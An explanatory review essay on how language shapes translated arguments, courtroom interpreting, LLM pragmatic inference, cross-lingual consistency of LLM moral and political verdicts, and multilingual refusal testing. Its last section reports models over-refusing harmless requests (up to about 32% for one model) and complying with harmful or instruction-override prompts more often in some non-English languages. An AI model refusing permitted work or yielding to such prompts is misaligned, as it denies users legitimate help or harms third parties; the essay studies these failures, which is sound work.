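One would expect this pattern if machines turned specific connectives into "and". In news, however, the evidence on contrast words points the other way. Kong and Macken (2025), in *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News*, had five translation engines and six language models translate 200 English articles into Chinese. The translations contained more words like "but" than 2,000 articles originally written in Chinese. The English articles came from outlets such as *The Economist* and *The Guardian*, and the Chinese ones from *People's Daily* and Xinhua. British commentary may contain more objections and concessions than Chinese state news, in which case the machines translated faithfully.

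Neither comparison shows whether a particular concession survived, because a system could drop some and add others elsewhere without changing the total. Researchers could find out by applying Yung and colleagues' method, which matches each connective with its translation, to the output of current language models. The Lost in Translation benchmark includes texts on links between sentences, but it scores them only after they have been translated back into English. There is little evidence yet that language models weaken arguments by changing connectives.

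### Lawyers' questions

Lawyers make much of their argument in cross-examination through questions. *How are courtroom questions interpreted?* (Hale, 2001) explains that lawyers tend to ask their own side's witnesses open questions, such as "What happened next?", and to put statements and tag questions (those with a short ending such as "did you not?") to the other side's. *Interpreting Questions in Courtroom Examinations* (Yi, 2023) found that statements were also the most common type of question in cross-examination interpreted remotely between English and Mandarin.

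In a typical example from Berk-Seligson's research, a lawyer asked a witness, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter left out the tag and asked in Spanish whether the witness had made a report. A witness can answer no to either version, but only the English version presents the report as a fact, so a witness who says no to it has to contradict the lawyer.

Such changes are common. Hale examined 1,957 questions that 13 interpreters translated into Spanish in New South Wales. She reports in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research* that they left out the tag 52.12% of the time. Angermeyer adds that they sometimes turned statements into questions, which Hale believes made cross-examination less coercive. Rigney's *Questioning in interpreted testimony* (1999) examines Rosa López's testimony at the O. J. Simpson murder trial and concludes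 that lawyers lose control over testimony when interpreters alter their questions. Hale reports that 40.4% of the Spanish versions of the 964 questions in that study changed the content or the force.

Interpreters also left out "well", "now" and "you see" almost systematically at the start of lawyers' questions. These words add no facts, but lawyers in cross-examination mostly use them to open a disagreement or a challenge, according to *Interpreters' treatment of discourse markers in courtroom questions* (Hale, 1999). For example, "Well, did you call the police?" can suggest that the witness's last answer was not good enough, and that suggestion is lost when the interpreter drops "well".

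Hale says interpreters leave these words out mainly because they don't realise that the words matter and because Spanish often has no direct equivalent. "So you went straight home, did you?", spoken with a falling tone, expresses sarcastic suspicion. According to Hale, any Spanish tag would turn it into a genuine request for information, so it is better to drop the tag and begin with *Así que* ("So"). Some of her interpreters did this. The 52% includes omissions that were the most faithful choice available, so it is not an error rate.

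A small exercise suggests that the lack of equivalents is only part of the explanation. The eleven interpreters who translated on paper for Hale kept more of the tags and discourse markers than the interpreters in court did, so they must often have found something suitable. They had more time, and most had more training, but the exercise doesn't show which of these helped.

Sometimes an interpreter removes a lawyer's argument. *Excuse me, the interpreter wants to speak* (Hale, 2001) gives an example in which a lawyer asked a witness how she knew that a man had been running. She answered in Spanish that her husband had told her the man was there, so she turned around to see. The interpreter said in English that she had turned around and seen him, which made her an eyewitness. The lawyer then asked, "So your husband told you, is that right?", to suggest that she was only repeating what she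 had heard. Instead of translating the question, the interpreter told the lawyer again that the witness had seen the man. The lawyer had to repeat the question before the witness could answer it.

Hale notes that these recordings cannot prove that the changes had any effect on listeners, and that researchers would need experiments to find out. The obvious experiment would put the same cross-examination to mock witnesses with and without its tags and statements, and count how often the witnesses accepted a false suggestion.

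Translating a question in the same form would not always preserve its force. Hale's review describes research on Aboriginal witnesses in Australia's Northern Territory, some of whom, out of politeness or respect, agree with whatever a questioner suggests. A leading question could influence such a witness more than it would most English speakers. When a lawyer asked one witness, "But the old man didn't go in the boat, did he?", the witness answered "Yes", and the interpreter had to explain that this meant the man had not gone. Angermeyer therefore has good reason to doubt the claim made for Hale's book that its results apply to any pair of languages.

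### Recognising a meaning and conveying it

An interpreter who omits a sarcastic tag question may well have noticed the sarcasm, but it is less clear that a language model making the same omission has detected the implied meaning.

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 578 items that native speakers wrote in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In some items the model chooses among four interpretations of an utterance, in others it decides whether one statement follows from another, and in the remaining 204 it translates into English. Native speakers rated four models' translations of 104 of the translation items (416 translations in all) from 1 (the speaker's intent is completely lost) to 5 (fully preserved, including tone and cultural nuance).

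Singh and colleagues report how well the ratings matched automatic scores but not how high the ratings were, so the study doesn't show how often models kept the speaker's intent. Each language also had only one rater, so it is unclear whether another native speaker would have agreed.

The automatic score COMET had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings overall, but only 0.77 to 0.81 within each language. Some of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from differences between languages, which are easier to detect than a lost nuance. COMET also missed some serious failures. In one Malayalam item, the speaker says, "Don't come here; stay where you are." Alibaba's Qwen3-32B translated the first part as "Come here". COMET gave the translation 0.78, while the native speaker gave it 1 out of 5.

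Singh and colleagues found that models that were better at choosing the right interpretation were not reliably better at translating. In Malayalam, the Indian model Sarvam-105B chose the right interpretation about 80% of the time, but its translations averaged only 0.36 on COMET. In Tamil, Cohere's Command-A chose correctly only about half the time but scored 0.74 on translation. These figures are only weak evidence about how well the models conveyed implied meaning, because COMET measures general quality more than intent, and Sarvam's Malayalam translations scored so poorly in every category that something more basic may have gone wrong.

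A model can preserve a speaker's meaning in translation without recognising it, and can also lose a meaning that it did recognise. In one Punjabi item, an aunt greets a latecomer with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", and all five models took this as a sincere welcome. Yet a word-for-word English translation keeps the sarcasm, because English speakers tease latecomers in the same way. In a Tamil item, a mother tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go", a conventional invitation to stay and eat. A model could know this and still give a literal translation that sounds like advice about hygiene.

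Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested only recognition, using 943 multiple-choice items in English and 943 in Mandarin. The items cover eight kinds of inference, including irony, indirect requests and deceit. All but 60 of the Mandarin items are cultural adaptations of the English ones. The remaining 60 in each language come from television comedies, and ten native speakers of each language answered these for comparison.

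The best of the eight models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged about 93% in both languages. On the comedy items, it scored above the native speakers' average in five of six comparisons and within a point of it in the sixth. Other models did much worse, especially the American ones in Mandarin. The four Chinese models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Mandarin, while the four American models, including Gemini, averaged 66% in English and 56% in Mandarin.

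The models' mistakes also differed from people's. On the Mandarin irony items, 76% of the models' errors came from taking the words literally, compared with 15% (3 of 20) of the native speakers' errors.

Gemini's results suggest that recognising an implied meaning is no longer the main obstacle for the best models, at least in English and Mandarin. But PILAPS gives the model a list of options, which includes the right answer and hints that a sentence may mean more than its words. A translator has to notice the implication without help and then find words that let a foreign reader infer it. PILAPS has no translation task, so it can't show whether Gemini would do this.

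### Whether translated arguments persuade

Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether a machine-translated argument is as persuasive to its readers as the original is to its own. *Multilingual Argument Mining* (2020) comes fairly close. It used machine-translated arguments to train software that judges arguments in several languages, and it identified the loss of properties such as quality in translation as a possible source of error. It checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals using BLEU, but changing "although" to "and" would hardly affect a BLEU score. The software's predicted quality scores also do not show whether an argument changed anyone's mind.

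*Mind the Gap!* (2025) measured how much people donated after reading charity advertisements that others had written in English and Spanish with the help of a language model. Which advertisement people read made little difference to donations, but those who thought an AI had written it were less likely to give, and gave less. The suspicion may not have caused this, since less generous people may also be more suspicious. Still, a test of translated arguments should hide who or what translated them and measure something that a good argument can change, such as agreement with its conclusion.

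Such a test would also have to allow for one audience being easier to persuade than the other. Researchers could write each argument in two versions, one with its concessions and causal links clearly marked and one with the same facts joined by "and". They would translate both and measure readers' agreement before and after reading. Suppose the marked version raises Spanish readers' agreement by 8 points more than the plain one, but the two translations raise English readers' agreement equally. Then the translator has probably lost what made the marked version stronger, however persuasive English readers find the two translations overall.

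## Moral judgments that change with the language of the prompt

A model that gives its own moral opinions has *value consistency* if it reaches the same verdict on a dilemma when the dilemma is faithfully translated into another language. It can hedge more in Japanese and sound blunter in German and still be consistent, as long as it blames the same person in both.

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* that a model that makes the same mistake in two languages is perfectly consistent but still wrong. A model can also be equally accurate in two languages without being consistent. If it gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right in both English and Spanish but fails on different questions in each, its answers may agree only 20% of the time.

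### What has to be ruled out first

A faulty translation can change the dilemma itself, for instance by turning a son who "couldn't" pay for his mother's care into one who "wouldn't". Researchers can guard against this by using several independent translations, or dilemmas that people wrote in each language.

Random variation can also look like a difference between languages. If a model blames the driver in 80% of runs in both Spanish and English, one Spanish run and one English run will still disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The wording of a question adds more variation. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that when researchers reworded survey questions about values, models' answers were much less stable than human survey responses, even in English. Testers therefore need to know how often verdicts change within one language before comparing two.

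If a tester records only the model's verdicts, poor comprehension can look like different values. Reading the model's explanations helps distinguish the two, as does comparing its score with that of random guessing.

A model may also keep its judgment and change only the way it says yes or no. A Japanese speaker who thinks Finn did nothing wrong may answer "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" with *hai* ("yes"), confirming the negative. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested for this with 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. The models judged up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. A fixed rule for interpreting the opening "yes" or "no" gave a judgment that contradicted the sentence that followed in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% of replies to plain questions.

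Plain questions have a weaker problem. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, but by different amounts. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by asking both whether the act was wrong and whether it was right, then averaging the share of replies that called it wrong across the two questions. In this invented example, the model leans towards "no" more strongly in language A.

| | Calls it wrong when asked "wrong?" | Calls it wrong when asked "right?" | Average |
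|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Language B | 65% | 75% | 70% |

A tester who asked only whether the act was wrong would report a 15-point difference in moral judgment where there is none.

With such habits averaged out, the models were fairly consistent across languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model's scores for the same story in two languages differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.15 for two models using the same language. The correlation between scores was 0.88 for one model in two languages and 0.81 for two models in one language. Both correlations are high partly because some stories are easy to judge. On the contested stories alone, they were 0.70 and 0.62, so switching languages still mattered less than switching models.

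### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, report much larger differences. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and a 2026 revision tests 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models reasoned step by step in the language of the prompt and then gave a verdict, usually on whether an action was permissible. The dilemmas came from four collections:

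- MoralExceptQA: 148 English scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule, perhaps with good reason
- ETHICS: a large English set covering common sense, duty, justice, well-being and virtue
- CMoralEval: Chinese scenarios with Chinese judgments
- UniMoral: 194 dilemmas per language, with judgments from speakers of that language

A translation system converted the first three into the other languages. On the English collections, a model's English verdict differed from its Spanish one 18% of the time, from its Russian one 20% and from its Chinese one 21%. These figures include any variation the same models would show within one language.

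Farid and colleagues mainly report how well the verdicts matched human ones, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. On UniMoral, the averages were:

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

They argue that translation can't explain the English advantage, because nobody translated these dilemmas. That is a strong argument, but comprehension could still be a cause. The lack of translation also means that the six sets of dilemmas may differ in difficulty.

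The Hindi score is below the roughly 0.5 that random guessing between two options would produce, which suggests a cause other than moral disagreement. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 0.93 in Hindi on the ETHICS questions about justice but 0.13 on those about duty. To score 0.13 because of unusual moral views, it would have had to reject the human verdict on nearly every duty question. More likely, many of its answers were missing or misread, because the prompts required a strict format. In one example in the paper, the Hindi reply contains no usable verdict.

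In the same example, a speaker says they have stopped exercising with their trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. The model called this reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively, which is a reason to stop. This suggests that the model was confused in Arabic rather than applying different values. The verdict would still mislead an Arabic speaker who relied on it.

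On the Chinese moral dilemmas in CMoralEval, models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. All of these scores are near chance, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether models do better on Chinese dilemmas when prompted in Chinese.

### Whether verdicts follow the speakers' values

If a model adapted to the speakers of each language, its judgments should reflect those speakers' values. UniMoral records the moral values of the people who judged its dilemmas, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Farid and colleagues tested whether these values predicted the models' choices. Care was not a significant predictor in any of the six languages, and none of the values were significant predictors in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness had opposite effects in English and Spanish.

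With only 194 dilemmas per language, the test could easily miss a weak relationship. The natural comparison is the same test on the annotators' own choices, because if people's values don't predict their own verdicts on these dilemmas, even a model that had adapted perfectly to those values would fail. The test therefore found no evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

The models' explanations varied less between languages than their verdicts did. A model judge classified Qwen3.5-27B's explanations as relying most on utilitarian reasoning, which weighs consequences for everyone's well-being, in every language except Hindi, where they relied most on duty. But many of the prompts named an ethical theory to apply, and one described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, so some of the similarity between languages probably comes from the instructions.

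### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When a model judges a Chinese dilemma differently from its English translation, it may be reading the story differently or reasoning about it differently. Standard tests can't separate these explanations because they change two languages at once: the *input language*, in which the story is written, and the *reasoning language*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separate them with a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of input and reasoning language.

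The study used 847 personal conflicts from Reddit, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval. Nine reasoning models from 2025 judged these in all four combinations. Baidu's Ernie is the clearest example, and the table shows how often it blamed the narrator of the Reddit stories.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
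| **English story** | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| **Chinese story** | 57.4% | 30.9% |

A standard test compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, which gives a gap of 24 points but doesn't show what causes it. Changing the reasoning language (across each row) moved the rate by 21.2 and 26.5 points, while changing the story's language (down each column) moved it by only 2.5 and 2.8 points.

Ernie is an extreme case. On average across the nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the rate of blame by 7.2 percentage points, and changing the input language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. When the researchers replaced their Chinese translations of the Reddit stories with Google Translate's, reasoning language still had about twice the effect of input language across eight models, so the result does not depend on one translator.

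The exact sizes of these effects are less certain. The paper's per-model rates on the Reddit stories give average shifts of about 11 and 7 points, but some of those rates must be wrong. Grok's listed rate moves by 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, which would require at least 19% of its verdicts to change, but the paper reports that only 12% did. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures.

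#### Changed rates and changed verdicts

Individual changes can cancel out in an overall rate of blame, as they can in a total count of hedges or connectives. Averaging the paper's counts over the nine models gives the share of individual verdicts that changed.

| | Only the story's language changes | Only the reasoning language changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Chinese dilemmas | 16.1% | 13.1% |

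By this measure, input language matters at least as much as reasoning language. The two measures give different results because reasoning in Chinese mostly pushed verdicts in one direction, while changing the story's language pushed them both ways. On the Reddit stories, about 68% of the verdicts that changed between English and Chinese reasoning went from blame to no blame.

The share of changed verdicts is the better guide for someone who wants to know whether their own case would get the same verdict in another language. Skorobogat and colleagues found that most models reason in English whatever the language of the question, so input language may be the only factor that affects many users.

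Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise. Li and colleagues ran each test once, with the models' random sampling turned off. Turning off sampling doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, so paraphrasing a story in English might also change some verdicts.

#### What the instruction changed

The prompt set a reasoning language and also gave the model an identity, for example, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." A model could respond by playing a Chinese person and guessing what that person would say.

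By the paper's count, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English about the Chinese versions of the CMoralEval dilemmas. It still blamed the narrator in 43.6% of them, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The description of a native English speaker apparently raised that rate by 12 points without any change in reasoning language. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instruction, reasoning language moved the rate by 5.2 points and input language by 3.5, which is probably a fairer estimate of the difference between the two effects.

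In a follow-up with 30 stories and three models, the researchers asked for answers in Chinese but told the models to keep the moral standards they would use in English. The instruction removed between 12% and 33% of the changes. Telling a model to be consistent seems to help only a little, though 30 stories are too few to establish how much.

#### Four models that looked balanced

Li and colleagues also divided the number of verdicts that changed with the reasoning language by the number that changed with the input language. They called a model balanced if this ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2. Four of the nine models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6) were balanced on the Reddit stories but fell below 0.8 on the Chinese dilemmas, where the input language changed more verdicts than the reasoning language did. A test that changes both languages together, or uses only one collection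 of dilemmas, would not show this difference.

The count of four depends heavily on the cut-off, which the researchers call illustrative. On the Reddit stories, three of these models had ratios between 0.81 and 0.84. If the lower limit were 0.85, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Magistral would change category. The ratios still fell substantially for all four models, and Claude's fell from 1.00 to 0.59. These drops may have little to do with culture, because the collections also differ in topic and style.

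### Whether models work partly in English

These shifts may occur because a model decides part of its answer in an internal form close to English and then converts it. A language model passes text through many layers, and normally only the last one produces words. The *logit lens* technique applies the final, word-producing step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would give if it stopped there. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used it and found signs of an English stage in Llama-2, a model trained mostly on English.

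In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that when models processed sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, their internal representations of words with a lot of meaning were first close to the English word and only later to the word in the target language. The researchers also changed the models' behaviour by adding a direction to their internal activity, which worked better when the direction was calculated from English text. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it shows that the English-like representation affects what the model does.

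Newer work suggests that the English stage is less general. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several techniques to the same internal states. The logit lens found much more English than a version adjusted for differences between layers, and more than a method that compares a state with the states typical of each language. When translating between two non-English languages, Llama-2 gave English words a fairly high probability in its intermediate layers, while the more multilingual Apertus did this far less. Whether a model "works in English" depends on the model and on the measuring technique.

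An English-like stage would not by itself make verdicts differ, because a verdict reached there and then translated should be the same in every language. The differences would have to arise before that stage, as the model reads the story, or after it, as the model writes. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) supports the second possibility for multiple-choice questions, where models became less accurate and less consistent as they moved from the shared stage to language-specific processing.

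Written reasoning could enlarge such differences, because each sentence a model writes becomes input for the next. A Chinese phrase that makes a parent's demand sound slightly more reasonable may lead the model to add a second reason in the parent's favour. This would help explain why the language of reasoning affects how often models assign blame. But this is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues saw only the text that models wrote, and the studies of internal states did not cover moral verdicts.

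### Political opinions by language

Results on political questions also vary with the method. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave their most left-wing and libertarian answers in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), however, found only marginal differences when it translated prompts about rival countries into Russian, French and Chinese. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found no change of stance in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, though some stances reversed between languages. The paper suggests that a model prompted in Turkish may draw on Turkish texts, which are more likely to support Turkey's side in the Aegean islands dispute.

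The largest of these comparisons, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), infers a model's stance from passages it writes instead of asking for its opinion. The study tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral ones between the two sides. A model's neutral writing on immigration has shifted with the language if it falls closer to the case against immigration in one language than in another.

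About 88% of all variation in this neutral point came from how the researchers worded the request within one language. The other 12% was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of that systematic part, or about 7% of the total, and the choice of model accounted for 12% of it, or between 1% and 2% of the total. No language leaned the same way on everything, so a company couldn't correct for the effect with one adjustment per language.

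This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that changing the model mattered more than changing the language. Translation may explain part of the contrast. Amayuelas and colleagues translated each short phrase in their prompts once and gave the same version to all 11 models. If the Greek phrase for "environmental policies" sounds slightly more restrictive than the English one, every model's answers will shift in Greek, and the shift will count as an effect of language. The models did share a pattern across languages, but either the translations or the languages themselves could have caused it. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two would require a second, independent translation. Huang and colleagues used two renderings of each story and asked about it in several ways, so one loaded phrase had less influence.

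Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether languages whose speakers have similar cultural values had similar neutral points. They found no match beyond chance.

### Is inconsistency a fault?

The argument that it is a fault runs as follows:

1. The model gives different verdicts on the same dilemma in different languages.
2. The language in which someone describes a dilemma doesn't change what happened or why.
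3. Two cases deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some morally relevant way.
4. So at least one of the model's verdicts is unjustified.

There is good evidence that models' moral verdicts differ with the language of the prompt, although noise, misreadings and answering habits make the differences look larger than they are. The principle that like cases deserve like verdicts is hard to reject. Most of the disagreement is about whether the language of the prompt is a relevant difference between cases.

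In one of the Reddit stories, a woman's sister and brother-in-law are staying with her after losing their home, and the couple shower together. She asks them to stop because it makes her husband uncomfortable. With English input and reasoning, a model blamed her for imposing on guests under great stress. With Chinese input and reasoning, it took her side, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Whether the couple's behaviour was rude depends on what people in that household expect, so a model that knew the family was Chinese could reasonably take Chinese family customs into account.

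But the story doesn't say that the family is Chinese, and it comes from an English-language forum. To defend the changed verdict as *cultural adaptation*, someone has to accept three further claims:

1. Some verdicts should depend on the norms of a community.
2. The language of the prompt shows which community's norms apply.
3. The model's verdicts move towards those norms.

Local norms plausibly matter for bathrooms and table manners, but most people think that local approval doesn't make cruelty or fraud right. Even in milder cases, someone has to decide whose norms count. In another of the paper's examples, the moderator of an online forum deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. The model called this censorship in English but excused it in Chinese, on the grounds that China emphasises "maintaining a clean cyberspace". That is official policy, and Chinese users may or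 may not agree with it.

The language of a prompt is a poor guide to which community is relevant. Spanish is the language of some twenty countries, and a Turkish engineer may use English all day at work. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared models' answers for 14 Arabic-speaking countries and found that the models distinguished less between the countries when prompted in Arabic than in English. The answer was the same for all 14 on 66.5% of the questions in Arabic and 46.5% in English.

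A model has the least reason to infer a user's culture from their language when the user has already said where they are from. Resck and colleagues give the example of a British user who asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare as the answer in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They asked three models from 2024 the same questions of everyday knowledge in eight languages and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stating a nationality raised average agreement only from 0.31 to 0.32 for one model, 0.41 to 0.42 for another and 0.58 to 0.62 for the third. A model that ignores a stated nationality on such questions may well ignore it in a moral dilemma too.

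The claim that verdicts move towards local norms has the least support. Farid and colleagues found little connection between models' choices and the values of each language's speakers, and Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with cultural values on political topics. Neither result rules out adaptation in particular cases, such as the shared shower. But a company that defends its model's inconsistency as cultural sensitivity would need evidence that the verdicts move towards local norms, and these studies don't provide it.

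Li and colleagues cite research in which bilingual people also judged some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often accepting more harm to one person for a greater benefit to others. This makes the models' behaviour less strange but doesn't justify it, just as it wouldn't justify a judge giving lighter sentences when working in a second language.

A better objection from supporters of adaptation is that if developers make a model consistent by giving everyone its English verdict, speakers of other languages get judgments based on norms they may not share. Resck and colleagues avoid favouring English by training a model towards the answer it gives in the most languages, which raised agreement by 0.07 to 0.10. But the model's most common answer is weak evidence of what is morally right, and it may still reflect norms that are common in English-language training text.

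Developers could instead name the relevant community in the question. They would put the forum moderator on a Chinese platform in one version and an American platform in another, and ask both versions in Chinese and English. A model could reasonably give different verdicts for the two platforms, as long as each verdict was the same in both languages.

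## Refusals that differ between languages

A refusal also conveys a stance, because it shows that the model objects, how strongly, and usually why. Suppose a user asks in English, "How can I read my sister's messages without her knowing?" The model replies that it can't help because the messages are private, and suggests talking to her. Its behaviour in other languages could differ in three ways.

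- It explains in Swahili how to read the messages.
- It refuses a harmless question in Spanish that it answers in English, such as "How can I read my old messages on a new phone?" Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*.
- It declines in Farsi too, but only by recommending an honest talk, so the user can't tell that the model objects to the plan.

The case for consistency is stronger here than for table manners, because the sister loses her privacy whatever language the question is asked in. But a model that refuses everything in every language is consistent too, so a test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

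### The joint government testing exercise

In January 2026, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom published *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which examines how well safeguards work across languages. The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The tests were run no later than February 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

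The full English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Only part of the set was used for some languages. Human annotators decided whether each reply was acceptable, meaning relevant and safe, and separately whether it was a refusal. A model judge labelled the replies in the same way, but the human label counted whenever the two disagreed.

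On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Other languages tended to score slightly lower than English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The models were worst at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. Privacy was an exception, as English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

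Small average gaps can hide larger differences. French and English differed by about one percentage point overall, but French scored 6 to 8 points higher on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points lower on attempts to override instructions. Unacceptable replies were about as common in Cantonese as in English, but they were often replies to different prompts.

The models also did not always reply in the language under test. One model answered 62% of one set of Japanese prompts in English, so its Japanese score partly measures its English replies. Most results come from a single run, and most languages had few annotators.

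Acceptability is also a poor measure of over-refusal, because a needless refusal is safe and so can be rated acceptable. In French, the models refused about 60% of the time, and the annotators found only a handful of those refusals unacceptable. The Farsi annotator noticed that one model often refused harmless questions, and that it was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English.

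Whether a refusal is needless can depend on the country. The Cantonese annotator judged replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired. A prompt about the poem was therefore no longer a valid test for copyright violations.

### Where the model judge and the human graders disagreed

The judge's labels differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, the figure was 5% or less.

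The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 prompts, excluding attempts to override instructions. These are the combined totals for both models, covering 800 replies.

| | Found by human graders | Also found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 376 | 217 (58%) |
| Unacceptable replies | 111 | 52 (47%) |

A screening tool needs to catch nearly all harmful replies, even if it raises some false alarms, and the judge missed more than half. The Japanese team nevertheless considers it promising for screening because it never called a reply unacceptable when the human graders had accepted it. The judge's true agreement with the graders may be lower than measured, because they could see its labels before choosing their own.

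The most common disagreement was over replies that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often counted the warning as a refusal.

The judge's errors also differed between languages. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply, while in Swahili it counted more replies as refusals than the human graders did. If a researcher used this judge alone, a model that refused equally often in both languages would appear to refuse more in Swahili.

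### Refusing without saying no

Vij and colleagues report that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct rejection, which would seem impolite. They base this on annotators' impressions and give no counts, and the French chapter quotes a refusal that opens directly with *Je ne peux pas* ("I cannot"). The evidence for Farsi is more detailed. English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones explained the problem first and sometimes never stated the refusal.

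An indirect refusal in Farsi is still faithful if Farsi readers understand the explanation as a "no", just as English readers understand "I cannot". But some of the Farsi replies also changed the message. When asked about creating malware, one model's English reply called it unethical and offered information on ethical software development. The Farsi reply described software development in general and did not mention malware. Neither reply gives harmful help, but only the English reader learns that there was an objection.

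In another case, a user asked about denying girls an education. The English reply strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi one said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The Farsi reply could leave a reader thinking that the question was open, but the annotation guidelines counted both replies as acceptable, so a safety score would not show the difference in stance.

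Researchers could test for such changes by asking readers in each language whether the model refused, what reason it gave and how disapproving the reply sounded.

### Harmless requests

Some models over-refuse more in languages with little training text, but others do not. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused eight of them in Zulu (2%), six in Swahili (1.5%) and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study that found the opposite pattern in one of two models, which refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili.

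The task can also matter. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models responded to requests to remove the hatred from hateful text. Wrongful refusals were substantially more common in Spanish, while refusal rates in Chinese were consistently low. Text length didn't explain the difference. The study suggests that the models were less sensitive to toxic language in Chinese, so the low refusal rate there may not be entirely a good sign.

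Some models can apparently detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models often answered harmful requests in languages with less training text, and refused an average of 9.8% of the harmless ones. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was still detectable in the models' internal activity, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

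The broadest comparison is *How I Aligned Your Model* by Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), who built matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in up to 60 languages. The two requests in a pair have nearly the same wording, but the harmless one replaces the dangerous details with innocent ones. The table gives results for five of the open models they tested, with the last two columns averaged over languages.

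| | Harmful requests answered, English originals | Harmful requests answered, translated versions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Testing only in English would make Olmo look perfectly safe and would lead a developer to overestimate Llama's failures in other languages. The translated versions also change details of each request, so language may not explain the whole difference.

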